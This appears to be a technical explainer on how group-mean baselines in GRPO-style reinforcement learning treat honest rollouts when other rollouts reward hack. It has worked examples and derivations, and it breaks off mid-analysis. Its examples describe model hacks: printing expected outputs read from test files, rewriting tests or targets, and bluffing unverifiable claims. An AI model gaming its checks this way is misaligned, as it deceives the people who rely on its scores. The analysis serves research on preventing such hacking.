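# How group baselines in reinforcement learning affect honest attempts when a model reward hacks

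## Policy gradients, baselines and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its attempts at a task with a number, the reward, and adjusting the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. In the group-relative form that spread after 2024, the model attempts the same prompt several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually the group's average reward, from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's advantage. It then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

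Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of records, and the reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The model produces eight rollouts. Two solve the task, three make a real attempt and fail, and three pass the tests by reading the expected outputs from the test file and printing them instead of sorting. Five rollouts therefore receive 1 and three receive 0, for an average of 0.625. Subtracting this average from each reward gives an advantage of +0.375 for both the real solutions and the hacks, and −0.625 for the honest failures.

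Rollouts that hack the reward count toward the average against which the algorithm compares the honest rollouts. As a result, the model may learn less from the honest rollouts, or even unlearn them. A different baseline might reduce this effect. The analysis starts from a result of the early 1990s about what a baseline can and cannot change.

### The policy gradient

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces rollout $y$ for prompt $x$. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, the average of $r(x,y)$ over the rollouts the model would produce. The reward comes from a test suite or a separate scoring model, and the algorithm usually cannot differentiate through it. REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient algorithms, differentiates the model's own log-probability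 instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

A policy gradient method samples a rollout, finds the direction in weight space that would make that rollout more probable, and moves the weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the rollout's reward. A single step may be poor, but averaged over many rollouts, the steps follow the slope of the expected reward.

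The policy gradient rule included a baseline from the start. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) multiplied the log-probability gradient by the reward minus the baseline, $r - b$, and required only that $b$ be independent of the output being evaluated, given the weights and the input. Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate, the average update is then proportional to the gradient of expected reward, whatever the value of $b$.

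### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

The proof takes one line, and Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in nearly this form. The baseline contributes the term $b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the update, and the average of that term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

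Probabilities sum to one at every setting of the weights, so the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights is zero. This argument requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled $y$, so that it can move outside the sum, and that $y$ be sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so that the probability in front cancels the one in the denominator. The baseline may depend on the prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that for language models it may also change from token to token, provided that the baseline for each token uses only the prompt and the text before that token.

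In the sorting example, $r$ is the reward the tests give. Subtracting a baseline that meets both conditions leaves the average update following the gradient of passing the tests, whether honestly or by cheating, so the baseline cannot make that update favor cheats more or less.

A baseline changes how widely individual updates scatter around their average. Suppose a policy with a single weight chooses output A or output B with probability ½ each, and A earns a reward of 101 while B earns 100. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight is +½ for A and −½ for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives an update of +50.5 and a sample of B gives −50. The average is 0.25, which is correct, but each update is about 200 times too large and half of them have the wrong sign. If 100.5 is subtracted from both rewards, every sample gives an update of exactly 0.25.

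The average reward is a natural baseline, though not always the best one. Weaver and Tao trace the proposal to Richard Sutton in 1984. They also report a result that Peter Dayan published in 1990 for choices between two outputs, in which the optimal baseline multiplies the reward of each output by the probability of the other and adds the results. For example, if A has probability 0.9 and earns 1 while B earns 0, the true slope is 0.09. Dayan's baseline is 0.1, and with it every sample gives an estimate of 0.09. With the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline, samples of A give 0.01 and samples of B give 0.81. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.24, compared with 0.03 when no baseline is used.

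Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward is the optimal baseline in a different case, a process that runs indefinitely and in which later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. In their three-state test system, the best constant baseline was about 0.6 of the average reward when later rewards counted for little, and it rose to very nearly the average as they counted for more. A rollout that ends and receives one score is closer to Dayan's case, so the group mean is a sensible default there, but their theorem does not establish that it is optimal. Williams found that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

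### The group mean

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) made the group mean the usual baseline for language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 64 rollouts per question, as a less resource-intensive alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. The critic will also learn to predict the reward that cheating earns. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the critic is commonly about as large as the policy and substantially increases memory use and computation.

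For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the simple form of the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

and the form in the 2024 paper also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In the sorting example, the standard deviation is 0.484, so dividing the advantages by it changes +0.375 to +0.77 and −0.625 to −1.29.

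There is an apparent flaw here. The mean $\bar r$ contains $r_i$, so the baseline depends on the very rollout it is judging, and Williams's condition fails. The leave-one-out mean repairs this by averaging only the other rollouts:

$$b_{-i} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

But the repair turns out to change almost nothing. Separating $r_i$ from the rest of the group mean gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\, r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - b_{-i}\big).$$

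Including a rollout's own reward in the group mean shrinks every rollout's advantage by the same factor, $(G-1)/G$. For one of the two honest successes above, the other seven rollouts average 4/7, so the leave-one-out advantage is 3/7, and multiplying by 7/8 gives 0.375. The factor changes no advantage's sign, and at a fixed group size the learning rate absorbs it, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out. Apart from this scaling, cheating affects honest rollouts the same way under both baselines.

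*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) is compatible with the algebra above, which concerns the update averaged over all the groups the policy might produce. The paper examines the advantage of an individual response, treating it as an estimate, from a finite group, of the response's advantage over the policy's true expected reward. That estimate can be systematically wrong for a single response while the average update still has the right direction.

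Dividing by the standard deviation is a more serious departure from the policy gradient. The divisor also depends on the rollout being evaluated, and it does not reduce to a constant. For a single prompt the effect is mild. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that, as the group size $G$ grows, GRPO recovers the policy gradient up to a positive scale, with an error of order $1/G$. But the scale differs between prompts, so the division reweights them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), drawing on earlier work, explains that with pass-or-fail rewards and in the large-group limit, an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of one half and about 10 at 1%. The same small improvement in pass rate therefore counts about five times as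 much on a prompt the model passes 1% of the time as on one it passes half the time. Here $p$ includes passes obtained by cheating.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the size of a reward gap. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models and agents, gives the example of a group of 16 in which one rollout outscores fifteen that tie. Its normalised advantage is +3.75 whether it leads by a full point or by 0.1 of partial credit. The recipe skips this division for its search agent because the reward there is noisy. A single rollout that reward hacks would also get +3.75 if it scored slightly higher than fifteen tied honest attempts.

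*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the version without the divisor Dr. GRPO. GRPO also divides each rollout's loss by its length, which reinforces short successes more strongly and penalizes long failures less. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. *Rufus-Air* removes the divisor but doesn't adopt the second change. Another variant, DAPO, filters out groups in which every reward is equal, since every advantage in such a group is zero, whether the rollouts all failed, all succeeded or all cheated. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this advantage collapse.

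GRPO and related methods are still widely used in 2026. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes group-based policy gradients as the dominant approach to training on automatically checkable rewards. DeepSeek, the company that published the 2024 paper, trains the specialist models for its V4 series with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merges them into one model by distillation.

### Hacks, honest successes and honest failures

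The three cheating rollouts are examples of reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) describe how it appears over a whole training run, with the measured reward continuing to rise while true quality stalls or falls. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy went down. The reward may come from a learned model of human preferences or, as in the sorting example, from a program with a loophole.

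A **hack** is a rollout that earns reward by exploiting a fault in the reward instead of doing the task. An **honest success** attempts the task as intended and solves it, and an **honest failure** attempts it as intended but does not solve it. The training algorithm receives only the rewards, not these labels, and in the sorting example a hack and an honest success both have a reward of 1. An attempt to cheat that earns nothing does not count as a hack here, and it enters the average as a zero, just like an honest failure.

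The sign of the advantage matters more than its size for whether a rollout gains or loses ground. Ono and colleagues show this with a first-order approximation. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the rollout's log-probability by about

$$\eta\, A_i\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Since the step size and the squared norm cannot be negative, the sign of $A_i$ determines whether a rollout's own term raises or lowers its probability. In a real update, the other rollouts' terms also change that probability, and the probabilities of two rollouts that share most of their reasoning will tend to rise or fall together.

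Their method explicitly assumes that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. The reward model makes an error, and the update reinforces a bad response that it should have discouraged. Under the formula $A_i = r_i - \bar r$, the sign can be wrong for two reasons. The rollout's own reward can be wrong, as it is for a hack, or the group mean can be wrong because other rollouts received rewards they did not deserve. Honest rollouts face the second problem even when the tests score them correctly.

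*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, notes that the training methods it compares all rely fully on the reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps. It leaves algorithms that are robust to such noise to future work.

### Where the rollouts came from

The proof above assumed that the current policy generated every rollout. Training pipelines often break that assumption, some of them on purpose.

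The behaviour policy is the model that generated a rollout, together with the prompt it was given. In ordinary GRPO, it is a snapshot of the model from just before the update. Data are on-policy if the current policy produced them under the prompt now being trained on, for instance eight fresh rollouts used for only one update. *DeepSeekMath* trained this way, making a single update after each round of sampling. If the algorithm takes several steps on the same batch, the data are slightly off-policy from the second step on.

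All other data are off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the examples of stored attempts from earlier versions of a model and demonstrations by human experts. Changing the prompt between generation and training also makes data off-policy. Suppose the model generates a rollout under an instruction not to touch the test file, and the algorithm then trains on that rollout with the instruction removed. The weights are the same, but the rollout was sampled from a different distribution than the one being trained.

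A data source is where a rollout came from, such as the current model, an older checkpoint, an expert or a different prompt. A group can mix sources, such as seven rollouts from the current model and one worked solution by a programmer. The choice of source has measurable effects even without hacking. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version drew the answers from the initial model, and the other drew them from the current model as it trained. The two performed about equally early in training, when the current model was still close to the initial one, but the second did clearly better later.

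The standard correction for off-policy data is the importance weight, the ratio of a rollout's probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. A rollout that is half as likely under the current policy as under the behaviour policy has a weight of ½, and an on-policy rollout has a weight of 1. PPO and GRPO apply these ratios token by token and clip them to limit how far one batch can move the policy. If the weights are exact and unclipped, and multiply the baseline as well as the reward, the baseline's contribution to the gradient still averages to zero.

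## Calculating what a hack does to the honest attempts in its group

Suppose the current policy generates all eight rollouts in a group, so that every importance weight is 1. GRPO then reinforces an honest rollout if its reward is above the baseline and discourages it if its reward is below. If the two are equal, the rollout adds nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of the advantage, because the divisor is positive. *CoRPO* (2025), which analyses the group mean's weaknesses as a baseline, omits the divisor because its results hold under several ways of normalising.

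To see how far hacks move the baseline, split the group into $h$ hacks with average reward $\bar r_{\text{hack}}$ and $G-h$ honest rollouts with average reward $\bar r_{\text{honest}}$. The group mean is

$$\bar r = \bar r_{\text{honest}} + \frac{h}{G}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{hack}} - \bar r_{\text{honest}}\big).$$

In the sorting example, the five honest rollouts average 0.4 and the three hacks average 1. The hacks raise the baseline by 3/8 × 0.6 = 0.225, from 0.4 to 0.625, which lowers every honest rollout's advantage by 0.225 whether or not it solved the task. Whenever the hacks outscore the honest rollouts on average, the honest rollouts' advantages sum to a negative number, even if some of those rollouts still score above the baseline.

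The table applies the calculation to four groups of eight. The last column divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Advantages | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hacks, one honest success, one honest failure | hacks 1, success 1, failure 0 | 0.875 | hacks and success +0.125, failure −0.875 | hacks and success +0.38, failure −2.65 |
| Seven hacks, one honest success | all 1 | 1 | all 0 | all 0 |
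| Four hacks, four honest rollouts with partial credit | hacks 1, honest 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7 | hacks +0.3, honest −0.1, −0.1, −0.5, −0.5 | hacks +0.90, honest −0.30, −0.30, −1.51, −1.51 |
| One hack, seven honest failures | hack 1, failures 0 | 0.125 | hack +0.875, failures −0.125 | hack +2.65, failures −0.38 |

These signals from single groups do not necessarily make honest behaviour less likely over a whole run, because a valid baseline's contribution averages to zero.

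### Hacks that score the same as honest successes

With six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, the honest success gets an advantage of +0.125. If the baseline were the mean of the two honest rollouts alone, 0.5, it would get +0.5. The hacks cut the honest success's advantage to a quarter and push the honest failure's from −0.5 to −0.875. Each hack also gets +0.125. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) notes that equally rewarded rollouts receive equal advantage under the group mean, however they differ.

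An identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* makes it easier to see where the update goes. For a group with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's update equals

$$\sigma\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\bar s_{+}$ is the average log-probability gradient of the rollouts that passed, and $\bar s_{-}$ is the same average for those that failed. Seven rollouts passed here, so the honest success supplies one seventh of $\bar s_{+}$ and the hacks supply the rest. The honest failure supplies all of $\bar s_{-}$. Most of this update moves the model from honest failing towards hacking.

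If the last failure also becomes a hack, all eight rewards equal 1, so each reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the division undefined, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The model then learns nothing from the one rollout that did the task. Removing the seven hacks from the baseline would not help, because the baseline would then equal that rollout's own reward and its advantage would still be zero.

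More generally, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of $(G-k)/G$, which is the share of rollouts that failed. Each hack that replaces an honest failure lowers the advantage of an honest success by $1/G$. That advantage can fall to zero but not below, because a pass earns the largest reward in the group and the mean cannot exceed it.

### Hacks that score more than honest attempts

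Now suppose the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Four hacks print the expected outputs and score 1, while four honest programs score 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The group mean is 0.7, so all four honest programs get negative advantages. If the baseline were the honest programs' mean of 0.4, the better two would get +0.2 and the worse two −0.2.

The better programs' advantage is still 0.4 higher than that of the worse ones, since the same baseline applies to all of them. But it becomes negative once hacks make up more than a third of the group, because the baseline rises by 0.6 times the hacks' share and a rise of more than 0.2 exceeds the advantage the better programs had without hacks.

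Honest attempts can also lose on average when each honest success outscores each hack. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for claims that a checker can confirm only in one direction. For example, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers that the program is buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a checker can confirm the answer. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so the reward accepts that answer unchecked. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a hack with a certain payoff $b$, which they call a bluff. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work, and otherwise earns nothing. In a group with $h$ bluffs, the expected advantage of an honest attempt is

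$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{honest}}] = \frac{h}{G}\,(pr - b).$$

This is the baseline shift from above, with $pr$ as the average honest reward and $b$ as the hack's reward. Suppose $p = 0.77$, the rate Bottman and Oblomkov measured for one of their starting models on a logic task, with $b = 0.6$ and $r = 0.7$. In a group of four bluffs and four honest attempts, the expected honest advantage is about −0.03. If three of the four honest attempts succeed, the group's mean reward is 0.5625, so each success gets +0.14 and each bluff gets +0.04. But the one honest failure gets −0.56, so the four honest advantages add up to −0.15. The expected honest advantage would be zero if $r$ were about 0.78.

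### One hack among seven honest failures

A single hack can give every other rollout in the group a negative advantage. Let the hack score $M$ and the seven honest failures score 0. The mean is $M/8$ and the variance is

$$\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7M}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{M}{8}\right)^2\right] = \frac{7M^2}{64},$$

so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,M/8$. Each honest failure gets

$$\frac{0 - M/8}{\sqrt{7}\,M/8} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx -0.38,$$

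and the hack gets $+\sqrt{7} \approx +2.65$. As in the *Rufus-Air* example, the size of the reward gap has cancelled out. Without the division, each honest failure would get $-M/8$, which is −0.125 beside a hack that scores 1 and about −0.001 beside one that scores 0.01.

If the eighth rollout had also failed, all rewards would have been 0 and the group would have produced no update. If it had been a genuine solution, the seven failures would have received the same advantage of −0.38, and the model would have learned to solve the task from the contrast.

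Detecting the hack and shrinking its advantage does not change the advantages of the honest attempts. Suppose a detector flags the hack and the training code multiplies its advantage by 0.1, from +2.65 to +0.26. The seven honest failures keep their −0.38, because the hack's reward had already entered the mean and the standard deviation. The eight advantages now sum to about −2.4 instead of zero, because the hack's +0.26 offsets little of the honest rollouts' combined −2.65. Even multiplying the hack's advantage by zero leaves the honest failures at −0.38. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more, where each of the other rollouts gets $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ whatever weight the hack's advantage receives afterwards. The paper's own method lowers the hack's weight before calculating the baseline.

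Changing the hack's reward before taking the mean has a different effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a stronger checker to catch some hacks during training and then replaced their rewards. In their LeetCode programming environment, a response earns 3.5 if it compiles and passes the tests and 0.5 if it only compiles. With two hacks and six honest failures that compile, the mean is 1.25, the hacks get +2.25 and the failures get −0.75. Replacing the reward of both hacks gives the following:

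- With a reward of 2, the hacks get +1.125 and the honest failures −0.375.
- With a reward of 0.5, the same as a failure, all eight advantages are zero.
- With a reward of −2.5, the hacks get −2.25 and the honest failures +0.75.

The last value is as far below the failure reward as the passing reward is above it. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that, in a group where every pass is a caught hack, this choice flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, with or without division by the standard deviation. A discount that still leaves the hacks above the failures weakens the signal but doesn't change the sign of any advantage.

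### Which reward designs can discourage an honest success

An honest success can get a negative advantage only if some other rollout in its group earns more. The effect of a reward design on honest successes therefore depends on how a hack's reward compares with theirs.

Equal rewards are common in coding environments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs in which a model that could not earn enough by solving problems shifted to rewriting the tests, which earned the same reward as solving them. In LeetCode, a hack and a correct program both earn 3.5. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained on Countdown-Code, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can cheat by rewriting the target. An honest solution and a hack both earn 1.2 there, and each group contains eight attempts.

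Countdown-Code also has a middle reward level. A well-formed answer that fails gets 0.2, while a malformed one gets 0. Hacks can remove the advantage that a well-formed failure has over malformed answers in the group baseline calculation. If one well-formed failure is in a group with seven malformed answers, its advantage is +0.175. Replacing one malformed answer with a hack lowers this to +0.025, and replacing a second lowers it to −0.125. The model's honest attempt to follow the format is then penalized, although its reward has not changed.

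Adding several rewards together can make a shortcut worth as much as a solution. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with one point for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. On a problem about remainders, a model trained for correctness alone gave a correct answer in 205 tokens, which would earn one point under the combined reward. A model trained on the combined reward gave a wrong answer in eight tokens, which also earns one point. Such hacks cannot push the long correct answer below the baseline by themselves, but short correct answers can, since they earn two points. The shortcut also earns its point almost every time, while an attempt to solve the problem sometimes earns none. As with the bluffs above, honest attempts can therefore score less on average than the hack, even when a successful one scores the same.

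| How the rewards compare | What hacks can do to an honest success |
|---|---|
| A hack earns less, and an honest success earns the maximum | Make its advantage smaller than if they had scored as failures, but leave it positive |
| A hack and an honest success both earn the maximum | Make its advantage smaller, or zero if every rollout passes |
| A hack earns more | Make its advantage smaller, zero or negative |

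Under the first design, an honest success gets zero advantage only if every rollout in the group is an honest success. A reward with partial credit belongs to the third design when a hack earns full marks and honest work rarely does. A reward with a bonus for speed or style also belongs there if a hack earns the bonus, a correct answer doesn't, and the bonus is worth more than the points for being correct.

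### What group size changes

Enlarging the group does not change the baseline shift if the share of hacks stays the same. With 32 hacks and 32 honest programs, and rewards in the same proportions as in the partial-credit example, the mean is still 0.7 and every honest advantage is negative.

When a group contains only one hack, the hack affects each honest attempt less in a larger group. If the hack scores 1 and the honest attempts all score 0, it lowers each honest advantage by 0.125 in a group of 8 and by 0.016 in a group of 64. If advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the reduction shrinks more slowly, from 0.38 to 0.13. In a small group, one hack can also turn an honest attempt's advantage from positive to negative. For example, if a group of four has a hack scoring 1 and honest attempts scoring 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.55 and even the best honest attempt is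 below it. Adding four honest attempts that score 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lowers the mean to 0.45, and the attempt scoring 0.5 is then above it.

Kim (2026, *MC-GRPO*) measured such sign flips on mathematics problems by comparing the sign of each rollout's advantage in a small group with its sign when the baseline was the mean of 128 rollouts. Flips were most frequent in groups of two and four. Kim also reversed a random share of the signs while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with groups of eight, and reports that a flip rate of 5% lowered accuracy by about 4%. This shows that the signs matter for learning, but the figure is only a rough guide to how much harm hacks would do, because Kim's flips were random, whereas high-scoring hacks always push honest rollouts in the same direction.

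Group size also affects how often all the rewards in a group are equal, which leaves the group with no learning signal. For pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of $p$, the probability is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates. Hacks count as passes in $p$, so a model that has learned to hack will get equal rewards in many groups on problems it cannot solve.

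If 95% of rollouts pass, mostly by hacking, an honest success in a group of eight gets zero advantage about 70% of the time, because the other seven all pass. In a group of 64, this happens about 4% of the time. The average advantage of an honest success is similar in both, at 0.044 in the smaller group and 0.049 in the larger one. But in the smaller group the advantage is usually zero and otherwise at least 0.125, while the true advantage, measured against the expected reward, is 0.05. This agrees with a theorem in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, which considers only groups with mixed rewards and shows that the estimated advantage is too high on average when the pass rate is above one half and too low when it is below. Larger groups reduce the problem but slow down training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, found that going from 5 to 20 rollouts per prompt quadrupled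 the time per training step.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Division keeps every sign but alters the sizes, and it does so most in lopsided groups. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantages for a group with $k$ passes out of $G$:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

In an evenly split group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles each advantage. If only one rollout differs from the rest, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples them. A single honest failure among seven passes gets −2.65, the lowest advantage possible for pass-or-fail rewards in a group of eight. A lone hack among seven failures gets the highest, +2.65. A hack is therefore reinforced most strongly when few other rollouts pass, which tends to be early in training, before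 the model has learned to hack often.

Some implementations, including the one used by Li, Wang and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by $G-1$ instead of $G$. If one hack is the only success in the group, each honest failure then gets $-1/\sqrt{G}$, which is −0.35 in a group of eight instead of −0.38. *Rufus-Air* reports +3.75 for one winner among sixteen, which also matches the sample standard deviation.

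With more than two reward levels, dividing by the standard deviation can favour honest attempts. In the earlier example, four bluffs earn 0.6 each and four honest attempts earn 0.7 each when they succeed. If all four honest attempts succeed, the centred advantages are ±0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so division turns the advantages into ±1. If one fails, the standard deviation is much larger, so division magnifies the advantages less. Before division, the honest advantages add up to +0.2 when all four succeed and −0.15 when one fails. After division, these totals become +4 and −0.69.

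Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the overall effect from one of their models' success rates on 1,000 training problems. With centred advantages, the expected push favoured honest attempts once $pr$ reached about 0.97 to 1 times $b$. With division, it favoured them once $r$ exceeded $b$, which for this model corresponds to $pr$ at 0.77 times $b$. They trained only with centred advantages, so the result for division is a prediction.

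## Deciding whether the baseline or the reward is to blame

Hacks lower the advantages of the honest attempts in their group, but this may not be why honest behaviour dies out during training. When the current policy generates every rollout, the baseline contributes nothing to the average update, as the proof in the first section showed. Taking the hacks out of the baseline would change the advantages in each group but not the average update. The fault would then lie with the reward, which scores hacks highly. Tian and colleagues blame the baseline instead, arguing that an undeserved reward distorts it and so changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. They regard this as a structural weakness of group-relative training. A policy small enough to solve by hand shows how far their objection holds.

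### A policy with three outcomes

Suppose a policy can produce only a hack (H), an honest success (S) or a failure (F). It has one adjustable number for each outcome, a logit $z$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_S} + e^{z_F}}.$$

Hacks and honest successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, so the expected reward is the pass rate $p = \pi_H + \pi_S$. The derivative of $\log \pi_i$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1-\pi_k$ if $i = k$ and $-\pi_k$ otherwise. Multiplying it by the advantage $r_i - b$ and averaging over the three outcomes gives the rate at which training changes each logit:

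$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = \pi_k (r_k - b) - \pi_k \sum_i \pi_i (r_i - b) = \pi_k\,(r_k - p).$$

The baseline $b$ has dropped out. To get the change in an outcome's log-probability, subtract the average change in the logits, weighted by probability:

$$\frac{d \log \pi_k}{dt} = \pi_k\,(r_k - p) - \sum_j \pi_j^2\,(r_j - p).$$

The table shows the results of these formulas for an early state, when most rollouts fail, and a late state, when most are hacks. The advantages are relative to the expected reward.

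| State | Outcome | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hack | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.264 |
| Early | Honest success | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +0.144 |
| Early | Failure | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 | −0.156 |
| Late | Hack | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.08 | +0.024 |
| Late | Honest success | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.01 | −0.046 |
| Late | Failure | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.146 |

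In the early state, honest successes become more common, but hacks increase faster. In the late state, an honest success becomes less likely even though its advantage is +0.1. Its logit rises by 0.01 per unit of time, while the hack's logit rises by 0.08 because the policy samples hacks eight times as often. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the hack's larger rise lowers the probability of an honest success.

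The next table splits the −0.046 by type of rollout for four baselines. Each contribution is the product of the outcome's probability, its advantage, and the dot product of its log-probability gradient with that of an honest success. The last column gives the variance of a single-rollout update, summed over the three logits.

| Baseline | Advantage of an honest success | From honest successes | From hacks | From failures | Total | Variance |
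|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +0.146 | −0.192 | 0 | −0.046 | 0.179 |
| 0.5, the honest rollouts' mean | +0.5 | +0.073 | −0.096 | −0.023 | −0.046 | 0.070 |
| 0.9, the mean of all rollouts | +0.1 | +0.0146 | −0.0192 | −0.0414 | −0.046 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.046 | 0.131 |

Honest successes become rarer at the same rate whether their advantage is +1 or zero. Using the honest rollouts' mean as the baseline doesn't change the average either, provided the algorithm also subtracts it from the hacks' rewards. But changing the reward so that hacks earn 0 would make the log-probability of an honest success rise, at a rate of 0.146 for these same probabilities.

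So the objection holds for the average update. But when hacks and honest successes earn the same, the reward does not favour hacks either. The log of their ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_S} = \pi_F\,(\pi_H - \pi_S),$$

which is 0.12 in the early state and 0.07 in the late one. Whichever outcome is already more common pulls ahead. If honest successes started at 0.3 and hacks at 0.1, hacks would be the ones to lose ground. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same dependence on the probability gap for any two equally rewarded solutions under GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove that in a softmax policy with exact averages, the solution with the highest starting probability eventually takes over.

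This result depends on how the optimiser converts the gradient into a step. A natural gradient method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, instead of by how much it changes the weights. For the three-outcome policy, this removes the factor $\pi_k$ from the logit update, and the log-probabilities change at the rate

$$\frac{d\log\pi_k}{dt} = r_k - p.$$

In the late state, hacks and honest successes would both grow at a rate of 0.1, so their ratio would stay at eight to one. Once the failures disappeared, hacks would make up 8/9 of rollouts and honest successes 1/9. If hacks earned more than honest successes, the log of their ratio would grow at a rate equal to the difference in reward.

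Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model GRPO this way and conclude that it preserves the ratios between correct solutions. This is compatible with the takeover result because the two analyses assume different kinds of step. Rad and colleagues also obtain constant ratios if each step penalises moving away from the previous policy. A language model matches neither case exactly because it has no separate logit for each kind of behaviour.

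### When the hacked share grows in a model with shared weights

All of a language model's behaviours depend on the same weights, so reinforcing honest successes can also make hacks more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this more general case for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker gives the reward. The checker stays fixed during training and accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, which are the hacks. The weights follow the exact gradient of the acceptance probability. The analysis includes no baseline, so a baseline cannot cause any growth in hacking that the analysis predicts.

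Their central quantity is the hacked share, the proportion of accepted responses that are hacks:

$$q = \frac{\pi_H}{\pi_H + \pi_S}.$$

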